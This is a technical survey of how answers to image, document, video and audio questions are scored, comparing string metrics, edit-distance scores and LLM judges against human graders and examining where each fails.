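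Some problems appeared even with short answers. If six workers say "no" and four say "yes", both answers score 1. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that this happens for over 13% of the yes-or-no questions.

### Adding more reference answers

GQA, another benchmark of questions about photographs, has only one reference answer per question, which a program generated from a structured description of the image. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, inspected 600 GQA questions. For 9.1%, a synonym or broader term would also have been correct, and for 7.0% there were several correct answers for other reasons. The reference answer was wrong for 6.7%.

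Luo and colleagues expanded each reference into a list of up to six answers, drawn from two databases of word relations and two sets of word embeddings. They used a language inference model to remove candidates that did not fit in place of the original word. The list for "batter" includes "batsman" and "hitter". Using these lists raised the LXMERT model's score from 60.06 to 64.55 on GQA, but only from 69.98 to 70.80 on the second version of the VQA benchmark, which already had ten answers per question.

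Three annotators checked the lists by deciding which entries could replace the original word, and the lists overlapped with the approved entries by 80.5%. Because annotators could only remove entries, this means that roughly a fifth were unsuitable, but it doesn't show how many good answers were missing. The annotators also reviewed one list per reference word rather than one per question, although "people" may be an acceptable substitute for "women" in one question but not in another.

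### LAVE

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) replaced string matching with an LLM judge. Its metric, LAVE, gives the judge a description of the task, eight graded examples, the question, the reference answers and the response. Yes-or-no questions have their own set of examples. A program first removes reference answers that occur less than a quarter as often as the most common one. The judge writes a short justification and a rating *r* of 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct), which is converted to a score of (*r* − 1)/2. In one example, the reference answers for the number of people in a picture are two, three and four, and the response "a few" is rated 2.

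The test covered nine combinations of system and dataset with 2,450 questions each, or about 22,100 responses. VQAv2 has ten reference answers per question and VG-QA has one, while OK-VQA includes questions that require outside knowledge. BLIP-2 and PromptCap answered without training on the datasets, and two versions of an older model, BLIP, were trained on a different dataset from the one used to test them. Five crowd workers marked each response correct or incorrect. Its human score was 1 if at least four marked it correct, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise. Agreement among the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62, and Mañas and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to ambiguous questions and responses.

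The table gives Spearman correlations with the human score. Each dataset column is an average over the systems tested on that dataset. Soft VQA Accuracy uses edit distance, described below, instead of exact matching. CIDEr is an n-gram metric from image captioning, and Sentence-BERT makes one embedding for the whole answer.

| Metric | VQAv2 | VG-QA | OK-VQA | Overall | Yes-or-no | Other questions |
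|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Soft VQA Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| LAVE, Flan-T5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
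| LAVE, Vicuna | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| LAVE, GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

LAVE with GPT-3.5 has the highest average on all three datasets. Its lead over VQA Accuracy is small on VQAv2, which has ten reference answers to cover different wordings, and large on VG-QA, which has only one. The two smaller judges are hardly better overall than soft VQA Accuracy, which takes almost no compute to run. That comparison also depends on the statistic. By Kendall's tau, soft VQA Accuracy falls slightly below the original version (0.546 against 0.558), probably because its finely graded scores cannot reproduce the many ties in the human scores. LAVE with GPT-3.5 leads on both statistics.

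LAVE's lead over VQA Accuracy also depends on which system wrote the answers. On OK-VQA, LAVE's correlation with human judgement was 0.61 for BLIP-2's answers, compared with 0.49 for VQA Accuracy, but VQA Accuracy was marginally ahead for the two versions of BLIP. Raters gave BLIP an average of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for the other two systems. Mañas and colleagues explain that exact matching is good at rejecting wrong answers, whereas a language-model judge sometimes accepts them. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

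VQA Accuracy was also better on yes-or-no questions, which made up 12.6% of the test. In 38% of these questions, the references included both "yes" and "no", so the judges had contradictory evidence. Judges also accepted indirect answers that raters might mark wrong, such as "tile" when the question was whether the floor was made of wood. An instruction to accept only "yes" or "no" helped GPT-3.5 slightly but did not help the other judges. Exact matching is the natural choice for these questions if the system reliably answers in one word.

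### Correct answers that VQA Accuracy rejects

VQA Accuracy scored 3,601 responses, or 16.3% of the test, below 0.5 even though at least four of the five raters accepted them. It gave more than 0.5 to only 379 responses with a human score of 0. Mañas and colleagues classified 400 of the 3,601 low-scored responses by hand. Some belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

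| Reason for the mismatch | Share |
|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34.25% |
| More or less detail than the references, or more words | 27.75% |
| Synonym | 21.0% |
| Broad or bad question, or generic response | 18.0% |
| Raters were wrong | 8.25% |
| Same stem or different formatting | 5.75% |
| Broader or narrower term | 5.0% |
| The system answered "unknown" | 3.75% |
| Unclear which object the question means | 2.0% |

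A judge can use the reference answers to recognise synonyms and wordier versions of them, but not most other valid answers. When asked what a skier's sticks are for, one person may write "balance" and another "pushing", and neither answer implies the other. LAVE improved most on synonyms and wordy answers, and had more trouble with broad questions and questions with several answers.

### Who saw the image and who saw the references

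The human raters in this test saw the image and the question but not the reference answers, while the judge saw the question and the reference answers but not the image. The raters therefore assessed whether each answer was true, while the judge assessed whether it matched what earlier annotators had written about the image.

The two verdicts agree on a correct response only if the references contain something close to it, the judge recognises the similarity, and the raters look carefully. A correlation of 0.69 reflects failures at all three steps. It roughly measures how well the references and the judge together replace a person looking at the image, which is what a benchmark's users want to know, rather than how well GPT-3.5 compares answers. The design also tests the references, because raters who never see them can't copy their mistakes.

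To estimate how often the missing image matters, Mañas and colleagues checked whether they could confidently grade 100 responses from the references alone. They needed the image for 12 and found it helpful for another 11, where the annotators had missed valid answers. These counts reflect the researchers' confidence, and they did not report whether their verdicts would have been right. Adding human-written image captions to the Flan-T5 judge's prompt raised the correlation on their development data only from 0.667 to 0.669. Captions rarely mention the detail a question asks about, so this is a weak test of whether the image itself would help a judge.

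### Edit distance and numbers in documents

Questions about scanned pages usually ask the system to find and copy some text, such as a date or an amount. A system may find the right place but misread a letter, and the usual score gives partial credit for this. It relies on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which uses the score for the benchmark DocVQA, divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string to obtain *d*, and scores a response *a* against the set of references *B* as

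$$\text{ANLS}(a, B) = \max_{b \in B}\,\begin{cases} 1 - d(a,b) & \text{if } d(a,b) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The benchmark result, average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), is the mean score over all questions. If the reference is "apple", the response "app1e" needs one edit in five characters and scores 0.8.

Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, point out that one wrong character in a number can change the answer completely. For the reference "18-29 year olds", the incorrect response "18-24 year olds" scores 0.93 and the correct "18-29 group" only 0.53. For the reference "Thursday 22 October", the incorrect "Saturday 24 October" scores 0.74, while the incomplete but accurate "Thursday" scores 0. In another example, they mistakenly list a score of 0.5 for "26" against the reference "12" because the two share a digit. Turning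 one into the other takes two edits, so the score is 0.

Their alternative, SMuDGE, has two parts. The match score *m* uses edit similarity for text but requires numbers to be the same, apart from scaling such as thousands or millions. For answers with both text and numbers, a wrong number reduces *m* to 0. The grounding score *g* measures how close the response's location on the page is to the reference's, and is 0 if the response does not appear on the page at all. The total is

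$$s = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Nourbakhsh and colleagues set α to 0.25, so location counts three times as much as a match. They chose this value because it made high scores coincide with well-calibrated confidence, not because it best matched human verdicts. The heavy weight on location partly undoes the strictness about numbers. For the reference "up to 12 milligrams", the misread "up to 1z milligrams" still scores 0.75 because it is in the right place. The correct "up to 12 mgs" scores higher, at 0.93, whereas edit similarity ranks the misread answer first.

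For the human test, the researchers picked pairs of responses that ANLS and SMuDGE ranked in opposite orders. Three researchers saw the question, the reference and both responses, and chose the response that deserved the higher score. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.82. After removing cases without a majority, the team had 28 pairs from DocVQA, 86 from its multi-page version and 66 from a benchmark of infographics. Most verdicts favoured SMuDGE on all three benchmarks. This supports SMuDGE's ordering where the two metrics conflict, but doesn't show how often they conflict or how accurate either is on ordinary responses. SMuDGE also made errors. For example, it gave the response "2. 72" a score of 0 when the reference was "2.72", because of the extra space.

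ANLS can also mislead developers about progress. *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) reports that training always raised ANLS, even when an LLM judge found that accuracy had fallen. The researchers had switched to the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, after finding that ANLS often contradicted their own verdicts. They also tried GPT-4o, which was stricter than they were. They gave no agreement figures for either judge.

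### Recent LLM judges

Recent checks on image questions report much higher agreement with human graders than LAVE's did. For *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark of scientific diagrams, three graduate students graded responses using the image and the reference. The LLM judge matched their majority verdict on 97.5% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.937 overall and 0.839 on the 70 most subjective cases. *DocScope* (2026), which asks about long documents, tested several judges on 150 items, and all had kappas above 0.91. In *MemEye* (2026), which tests visual memory, the judge agreed with a single annotator on 69 of 71 responses. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that agreement rate is wide, from about 90% to 99%.

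Stronger judges probably account for part of the improvement, but the task is also easier. The graders for *Diagram-MMU* saw the reference and followed the same guidelines as the judge, and *MemEye*'s annotator only decided whether a response conveyed the same information as the reference. Gaps in the references lowered LAVE's correlations, but they hardly affect a judge's agreement with human graders who use the same references.

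*GRASP* (2026) examines one judge's errors in more detail, on questions about medical images. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw only text and decided whether a response meant the same as the reference. Two physicians who could also see the image labelled 200 pairs of answers. When the physicians agreed with each other, they upheld 66 of the judge's 67 "same" verdicts, so wrong "same" verdicts were rare. On pairs chosen because their answers differed slightly, the judge agreed with the physicians only 78.3% of the time, a weakness that an average over mostly easy pairs would have hidden.

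Some checks provide weaker evidence. For *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four annotators rated the appropriateness of the judge's verdicts on 250 responses instead of grading the responses themselves. Agreement was high (Spearman correlation 0.81), but people who have seen a verdict may be inclined to accept it. The judge's remaining errors came mostly from superficial keyword matching and leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compared 13 judges on questions about charts, but used the verdicts of two other models as the standard, so its results don't establish agreement with people. Comparisons with human judgement in *CUS-QA* (2025) do favour LLM judges on image questions, where the other metrics did much worse than on text.

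### Whether the judge needs the image

The most direct test comes from *VisTW* (2025), a benchmark in Traditional Chinese. Several judges scored responses from four models, once with the image and once without, and had the reference answer both times. Three people rated each response. The Spearman correlation between the judges' average score and the human ratings was 0.846 when the judges had the image and 0.847 when they didn't. The image evidently adds little when the reference already contains what the question asks about.

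Judges make little use of the image, even when they have no reference answer. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, and compared their choices with human preferences. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. Across all six judges and both benchmarks, adding the image raised agreement by at most four percentage points.

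The judges instead favoured whichever answer gave more information. When people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other was wrong, the judges' accuracy was between 41 and 59 points lower than on the remaining pairs. One question asked for the name of a park that the image didn't show. The judge preferred an answer with an invented name to one that said the name wasn't visible, although the same model, when asked directly, recognised that the image gave no name. Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct both answers against the image, then compare them with the corrected version as a substitute reference. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. The bias may be smaller when a judge only has to mark an answer right or wrong, because detail is a legitimate advantage when choosing between answers. But *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*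 (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that rated single answers without a reference. The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation.

Adding an image can also change verdicts when it shouldn't. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen judges whether a phrase in a sentence was figurative or literal, and told them to ignore any image. Adding an image changed about 20% of the labels, whether it fitted the sentence or contradicted it. Agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% throughout, because the changes for better and worse cancelled out. The task isn't question answering, and the images were irrelevant by design, but the same effect could be present in *VisTW* despite its nearly identical correlations, with the image correcting some verdicts and spoiling about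 as many others.

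## Tests on questions about video

Judges of image answers gain little from seeing the image when the reference already contains the answer. Judges of video answers usually read a text, such as a reference answer, a caption or a list of facts, instead of watching the video, because watching takes a human grader time and takes a model a lot of computation.

### From single words to GPT-3.5

Exact match was adequate for scoring the first benchmarks with open questions about video, because answers were short and models of that period typically picked a word from a fixed list. MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, both from 2017, derived their questions automatically from captions of short clips, and each answer was a single word. Many questions in TGIF also have one-word answers. In ActivityNet-QA, which uses longer videos, answers average 1.9 words, as Shaar, Thymes and colleagues note in *LF-VideoQA* (2026).

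Chat models answer in sentences, so their answers fail exact match. For Video-ChatGPT, a 2023 model that holds conversations about videos, Maaz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each response with the reference and return a yes-or-no verdict and a score from 0 to 5. Many later papers adopted this method, but not always with the same settings. *MM1.5* (2024), a report on a family of image and video models, used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 for two benchmarks and the March 2023 version for a third, to match that benchmark's original set-up. On the third, it counted a score of 3 or more as correct, whereas Kendre and colleagues say that usually only a 4 or 5 counts.

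Changing the version of the judge creates a similar problem. If a 2023 model scored 60% with one version and a 2024 model scores 65% with another, the five-point difference combines any improvement in the answers with any change in grading. Checking the old version against human judgement doesn't establish how strict the new one is. Researchers can separate the two effects only by regrading the old responses with the new version, which requires someone to have kept those responses.

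Researchers also varied the evidence given to the judge. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) includes one prompt for ChatGPT to grade an answer from a caption of the video, and another for GPT-4V, which accepts images, to grade it from video frames. The caption takes less compute to process, but a judge that reads it can't confirm any detail the caption leaves out.

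Validation received more attention in two benchmarks from 2024. OpenEQA, whose questions concern recordings of indoor spaces, used a metric called LLM-Match, in which GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. Its makers reported that these ratings agreed closely with human ratings. Neptune, a benchmark of longer videos, came with GEM, a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma trained to recognise equivalent answers. Anyone can store and rerun GEM, so its judgements need not change when a company updates its service. Word-overlap metrics were by then becoming less popular. *Grounded Multi-Hop VideoQA in Long-Form Egocentric Videos* (2024) considers them suitable only for answers of up to five words and uses GPT-4o as its main judge.

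### How recent benchmarks check their judges

Several video benchmarks from 2026 checked their judge, but in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asks about events that often last less than a second, and its graders did not see the judge's verdicts. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) asks about recordings of one to nine hours, and its graders did see the verdicts. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), three people agreed on a joint verdict about descriptions of dangerous situations on the road. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared graded scores for answers about film clips. *LF-VideoQA*, which covers whole films, compared LLM judges with one another. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tested whether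 a judge can tell if a model has identified what is false or manipulated in a video.

| Benchmark | Material | Human graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moment-Video* | 764 responses from one model | three, each compared separately | 96.7–97.5%, kappa 0.87–0.90 |
| *When Seeing Is Not Believing* | 182 points for each of two models | three, majority vote | 94.5% and 90.7%, kappa 0.89 and 0.81 |
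| Lee and colleagues | 600 sampled responses | two, shown the verdict | kappa 0.61 |
| Lee and colleagues | all 300 responses to the test questions | two, shown the verdict | 99.0% of verdicts upheld |
| Manalu and colleagues | 100 clips, five models | three, joint verdict | kappa 0.96 |
| *CineMME* | 110 responses scored from 0 to 10 | two, averaged | Pearson's *r* 0.758 |
| *LF-VideoQA* | 27,875 verdicts on single claims | none | kappa 0.71–0.78 between LLM judges |

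### Grading with and without the judge's verdict

The graders for *Moment-Video* saw only the response and the reference answer, not which model had written the response or what the judge had decided, so the judge's decision could not influence them. The 764 responses, all from Gemini-3-Flash, cover every open question in the benchmark. Most were wrong, so a program that rejected every response would have agreed with the graders about 85% of the time. The kappas of 0.87 to 0.90 are therefore more informative than the 97% raw agreement.

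Liu and colleagues emphasise the judge's low false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that it accepted, which they give as 1.07% to 2.14%. Together with the accuracy and F1 scores they publish, this rate determines all four counts for each grader. But the counts show a problem. The judge gave one set of verdicts, so the number of responses it accepted should be the same whichever grader it is compared with. Taken at face value, the figures have the judge accepting 114, 109 and 106 responses, and all three graders accepting exactly 111. The likely explanation is that the calculation swapped the roles of judge and grader. With the roles reversed, the judge accepted 111 responses every time:

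| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Only the judge accepts | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the grader accepts | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Both reject | 639 | 643 | 646 |

On this reading, the judge accepted 1.7% to 1.8% of the responses that graders considered wrong, and rejected 6.6% to 12.3% of those they considered correct. The judge still rarely accepts a wrong response, and kappa is the same on either reading. However, the check covers only one model's responses, and nearly half of the benchmark's questions ask for a count, which is easier to compare than a description.

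*When Seeing Is Not Believing* has a harder matching task. A response gets credit only if it names the specific manipulation, such as a changed identity or a false sequence of events, rather than just saying that the video is misleading. Three annotators applied the same rubric as the LLM judges. On GPT-5.5's responses, the majority verdict of the LLM judges was too lenient on 4 of the 182 points and too strict on 6. On Qwen-3.5-Plus's responses, it was too lenient on 8 and too strict on 9. Raw agreement for GPT-5.5 is 94.5%, lower than in *Moment-Video*, but kappa is about the same because right and wrong verdicts are more evenly balanced.

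Lee and colleagues gave their two annotators the response, the reference and the judge's verdict, and asked whether the verdict was correct. This is quicker than grading from scratch, but seeing the verdict can bias annotators towards accepting it, as in *What Users Leave Unsaid*. Without a comparison group that did not see the verdicts, the size of this effect is unknown. One way to measure it would be to reverse a random selection of verdicts before showing them, then count how many of the reversed verdicts annotators accept.

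The judge's measured accuracy also depends on how the annotators' decisions are counted. On the 300 test responses, a verdict counted as upheld unless both annotators rejected it, which happened only three times. The reported figures imply that another 19 verdicts were rejected by only one annotator. Thus 99.0% of verdicts were upheld under this rule, 95.8% of the 600 individual judgements agreed with the judge, and both annotators approved 92.7% of the verdicts. On the separate sample of 600 responses, both annotators rejected only 2.2% of the verdicts, but kappa was 0.61, which would mean only about 80% agreement if half of the responses had been correct.

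### Joint verdicts and averaged scores

Some researchers compare a judge only with verdicts on which all human graders agree. Dropping the other responses removes the hardest cases and makes the judge look better than it will in use. Manalu and colleagues required unanimity but kept every response by having the three evaluators discuss disagreements until they reached a decision.

The comparison covers 100 clips and the responses of five models. DeepSeekV3 reached an average kappa of 0.96 with the joint verdicts, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.85. A panel of three cheaper models reached only 0.54, probably in part because it accepted a response if at least one member did. If each member wrongly accepts 10% of wrong responses, and their errors are independent, the panel accepts 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. This rule is especially harmful here because most responses in the benchmark are wrong.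 The gap between the three judges also suggests how much a benchmark's scores for the same responses could change with the grading model.

The kappa of 0.96 is not directly comparable with the 0.87 to 0.90 in *Moment-Video*. Discussion removes oversights by individual graders, so a good judge should agree more with a joint verdict than with any one person. The joint verdict also doesn't show how often the three evaluators disagreed at first, which would have indicated how hard the task is for people.

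Manalu and colleagues also ran DeepSeekV3 as the judge five times on responses from five models, and the standard deviation of each model's average accuracy was below 0.4 percentage points. But the average for one model, the 8B version of InternVL3.5, was 10.84% in these runs and 8.64% in the main results, a difference of more than nine times that model's standard deviation. The two evaluations may have used different sets of responses, or the judge's behaviour may have changed between them. Scores that vary little within one series of runs can still differ in another evaluation.

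*CineMME* uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge to score open answers from 0 to 10 for both the conclusion and the reasoning. Two experts scored 110 responses with the same rubric.

| Comparison | Pearson's *r* | Weighted kappa | Average gap in points | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.752 | 0.745 | 1.15 | 71.8% |
| Judge and the experts' average | 0.758 | 0.721 | 1.28 | 58.2% |
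| Judge and expert 1 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 1.20 | 63.6% |
| Judge and expert 2 | 0.659 | 0.638 | 1.55 | 51.8% |

The first two correlations make the judge look as good as an expert, but an average of two scores contains less noise than either score alone. If the experts' scores have the same spread, the judge's correlation with their average follows from the other three correlations:

$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + r_{12})}} = \frac{0.753 + 0.659}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.752}} \approx 0.754$$

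Here *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the judge's correlations with each expert, and *r*<sub>12</sub> is the experts' correlation with each other. The result is close to the published 0.758, so averaging the experts' scores explains why the judge appears to match them. It is fairer to compare the judge's average correlation with individual experts, 0.706, to the experts' correlation with each other, 0.752. This difference is uncertain, because with 110 responses the interval for a correlation of 0.752 runs from about 0.66 to 0.82. The gap is larger in the last column, where the judge is within one point of an individual expert much less often than the experts are of each other.

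### Agreement between judges

In *LF-VideoQA*, three LLM judges labelled the same claims, and kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.714 to 0.778. This kind of check can cover tens of thousands of verdicts, but it can't establish that the verdicts are right. For example, two judges that each grade 90% of responses correctly would agree on 80% of responses if they never made a mistake on the same one, and on 100% if they made exactly the same mistakes.

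Disagreement is more informative, because two different verdicts on one claim can't both be right. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models from different companies judged whether videos supported the claims that cited them, and all three agreed on 87.7% of the claims. At least one must have been wrong on each of the other 12.3%, unless the claim had no clear answer. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed on more than 96% of claims, while GPT-5.2 was stricter. A majority vote would usually go against GPT-5.2, but the agreement figures don't show whether it was too strict or the other two were too lenient. The judges read each video's transcript, title and description instead of watching it, so a gap in those texts could mislead all three.

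Models from the same family may share more errors. The highest kappa in *LF-VideoQA* was between two GPT-5.6 models. In *CineMME*, the scores of two Qwen judges correlated at 0.808, more than the main judge's scores correlated with either expert's. This agreement could come from shared errors, but the models might also apply the rubric more consistently than people do.

### When the reference is wrong

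Graders who don't watch the video can't tell when a reference answer is wrong. In one example from Manalu and colleagues, the reference describes a pedestrian who steps in front of a car at night, and a model's response describes a cyclist. The judge correctly marked this as a mismatch, but nobody could tell from the two texts alone which was true. If the reference were wrong, the judge and the human graders would make the same error, and that shared error would count as agreement.

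Whether this matters depends on how carefully the benchmark's makers checked the references. Manalu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 draft each description from three frames and the known type of event. An annotator then corrected the draft against all the frames, and a panel of three had to approve it unanimously. For *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos*, two annotators watched the relevant clips for 577 questions, and for 96.9% of the questions both considered the reference answer a reasonable inference from the clip.

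*Moment-Video* offers less direct evidence. Fifteen people watched videos and answered 20 questions each, and 84.3% of their answers matched the reference. The other 15.7% could result from viewers' mistakes, faulty references or ambiguous questions. Two annotators had checked every question against its video while the benchmark was being built, so viewers' mistakes may well explain most of the mismatches. A stronger test would follow the design of Mañas and colleagues, with raters watching each clip and grading responses without seeing the references.

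### Long answers and lists of facts

A single reference answer is less useful when a good response needs several sentences. One question in *LF-VideoQA* asks how a character's trust in another has changed since they met, and the evidence comes from three scenes spread over 83 minutes of film. The benchmark therefore gives the judge a list of claims for each question. Core claims belong in a complete answer, while context claims may be missing but must not be contradicted. The judge marks each claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted, which gives two scores:

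$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{core claims asserted}}{\text{all core claims}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims asserted}}{\text{claims asserted} + \text{claims contradicted}}$$

Only claims on the list count towards precision, so a response that invents a scene isn't penalised unless the invention contradicts one of them. The lists also contain errors. Two annotators checked 494 claims, and both considered 80.4% of them factually supported. OpenAI models wrote the questions and claims, checked them against the screenplays and graded the responses, so some errors may have passed every step.

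In *MovieRecapsQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues check the claims in a response against facts about the film. The facts come from YouTube videos that retell a film in about ten minutes, with a narrator describing the scenes on screen. GPT-4.1 turned the narration into short statements and wrote 8,231 questions from them. GPT-4.1 mini receives the facts for a question and the subtitles for that part of the film, then scores the response from 0 to 5 for factuality and for relevance. This method can penalise an invented detail, but it may also penalise a true one that the narrator didn't mention.

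The evidence for this judge is indirect, because the main paper reports no human grading of the responses. Instead, five people answered 118 of the questions, and the judge scored their answers. The table compares the judge's factuality scores with ROUGE-L and the correctness score of HELMET, an existing LLM judge that checks a response against one reference answer.

| Source of the answers | ROUGE-L | HELMET correctness, 0–3 | Factuality, 0–5 |
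|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.23 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| MiniCPM-o | 0.24 | 1.27 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 1.82 | 3.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.26 | 1.23 | 3.47 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.28 | 1.29 | 3.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.22 | 1.35 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 1.43 | 3.99 |
| People, average | 0.16 | 0.98 | 4.01 |
| People, best of five | 0.19 | 1.26 | 4.59 |

People score lowest on ROUGE-L, tie with the weakest model on HELMET correctness, and score highest on factuality. Shaar and colleagues conclude that only the fact-based judge agrees with human preference. People who have watched a clip can reasonably be expected to answer well, so a metric that ranks them last deserves suspicion. But the average person's lead over GPT-4o on factuality is only 0.02 points, far less than the sampling error with 118 questions, and the models' averages cover the whole benchmark rather than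 those 118. The "best of five" row takes the highest score for each question, which would raise the result even if all five people were equally good.

Shaar and colleagues also argue that their metric separates models better because its scores vary more. The extra variation comes mostly from the longer scale. The gap between the best and worst model is 1.03 points out of 5 on factuality, or 21% of the scale, and 0.84 points out of 3 on HELMET correctness, or 28%. Even a wider spread would not show that the metric ranks the models correctly. The two judges differ most on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranks first of the seven models on correctness and fifth on factuality. Human grades for a few hundred of its responses would help decide which judge to trust.

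The judge's evidence may also affect one of the benchmark's main findings. Proprietary models scored 0.49 to 0.73 points higher on factuality when they received only the dialogue than when they also received the video, and the largest gain was on questions about visual details. Shaar and colleagues infer that visual input disrupts these models. But the judge can read the dialogue and cannot see the video, so it can confirm a detail that a model took from the subtitles but may treat a true visual detail as unsupported because the narrator left it out. Both explanations fit the scores, and only graders who watch the clips could tell which is right.

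## How answer style distorts comparisons between metrics

In *MovieRecapsQA*, people's answers scored lower than any model's on ROUGE-L but higher than any model's on factuality. This can happen when a metric's scores depend on an answer's style (its length, type and level of detail) as well as its correctness. Different metrics are less reliable for different styles, so the mix of styles in a sample can determine which metric looks best.

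### How each kind of answer misleads a metric

The table shows eight responses and their scores, computed after the usual clean-up. Containment compares whole words. Recall, one of the two components of token F1, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. The four examples about sounds are adapted from *AURA Score* (Dixit, Deshmukh and Raj, 2025), a study of questions about audio recordings.

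| Question | Reference | Response | Right? | Containment | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is only one bird chirping? | no | No, I can hear several birds chirping at once | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Is there a dog barking? | yes | There is a dog barking | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Is the door open? | The door is open | The door is not open | no | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| How far is the station? | 5 km | 5,000 metres | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
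| How fast did sales grow? | 1.5% | 15% | no | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Who came first, second and third? | Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda | Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda | no | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What is rustling like paper? | metal | Aluminum foil | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| What is the main sound? | The main sound here is a cat meowing | The main sound here is a dog barking | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These are deliberately awkward cases, but on token F1 every wrong response scores higher than every right one.

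Length causes the low score in the first row. Token F1, BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all penalise words that the reference lacks. Containment and recall ignore extra words, which helps here, but they also accept wrong responses that mention the reference in passing. LLM judges have length biases that differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026, unrelated to the chart study of the same name) added filler to responses and had judges choose between the long and short versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, where positive values mean a preference for the longer version. Each value comes from only 50 pairs, and choosing between two responses is a different task from grading one against a reference.

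A response to a yes-or-no question can mean "yes" without using the word, and a metric that doesn't take the question as input cannot detect this. Adding "not" to a full-sentence answer can also make it wrong while barely changing its word overlap with the reference. Embeddings often fail to reflect the change too. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the other scored them equally. For one model, the cosine similarity was 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase, so any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the opposite claim. Across many sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the negation scored higher than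 the paraphrase in about 23% of cases.

The clean-up before scoring can cause errors with numbers. It removes punctuation, which turns both "1.5%" and "15%" into "15", so even exact match treats them as the same answer. Embedding metrics are also unreliable with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on financial statements, where 2% growth and 20% growth mean very different things, and found that the models generally struggled to capture such details. Differences in units can make a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. If the reference answer is "5 km", the correct answer "5,000 metres" has a token F1 of 0 because it shares no words with the reference, while the wrong answer "5 miles" scores 0.5.

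Some programs parse answers as numbers or formulas before comparing them, so that "1/2" can match "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys studies of such programs, which developers also use to reward models during training. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Acceptance also varies with the settings, from 53.8% to 95.2% across four configurations tested on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the references.

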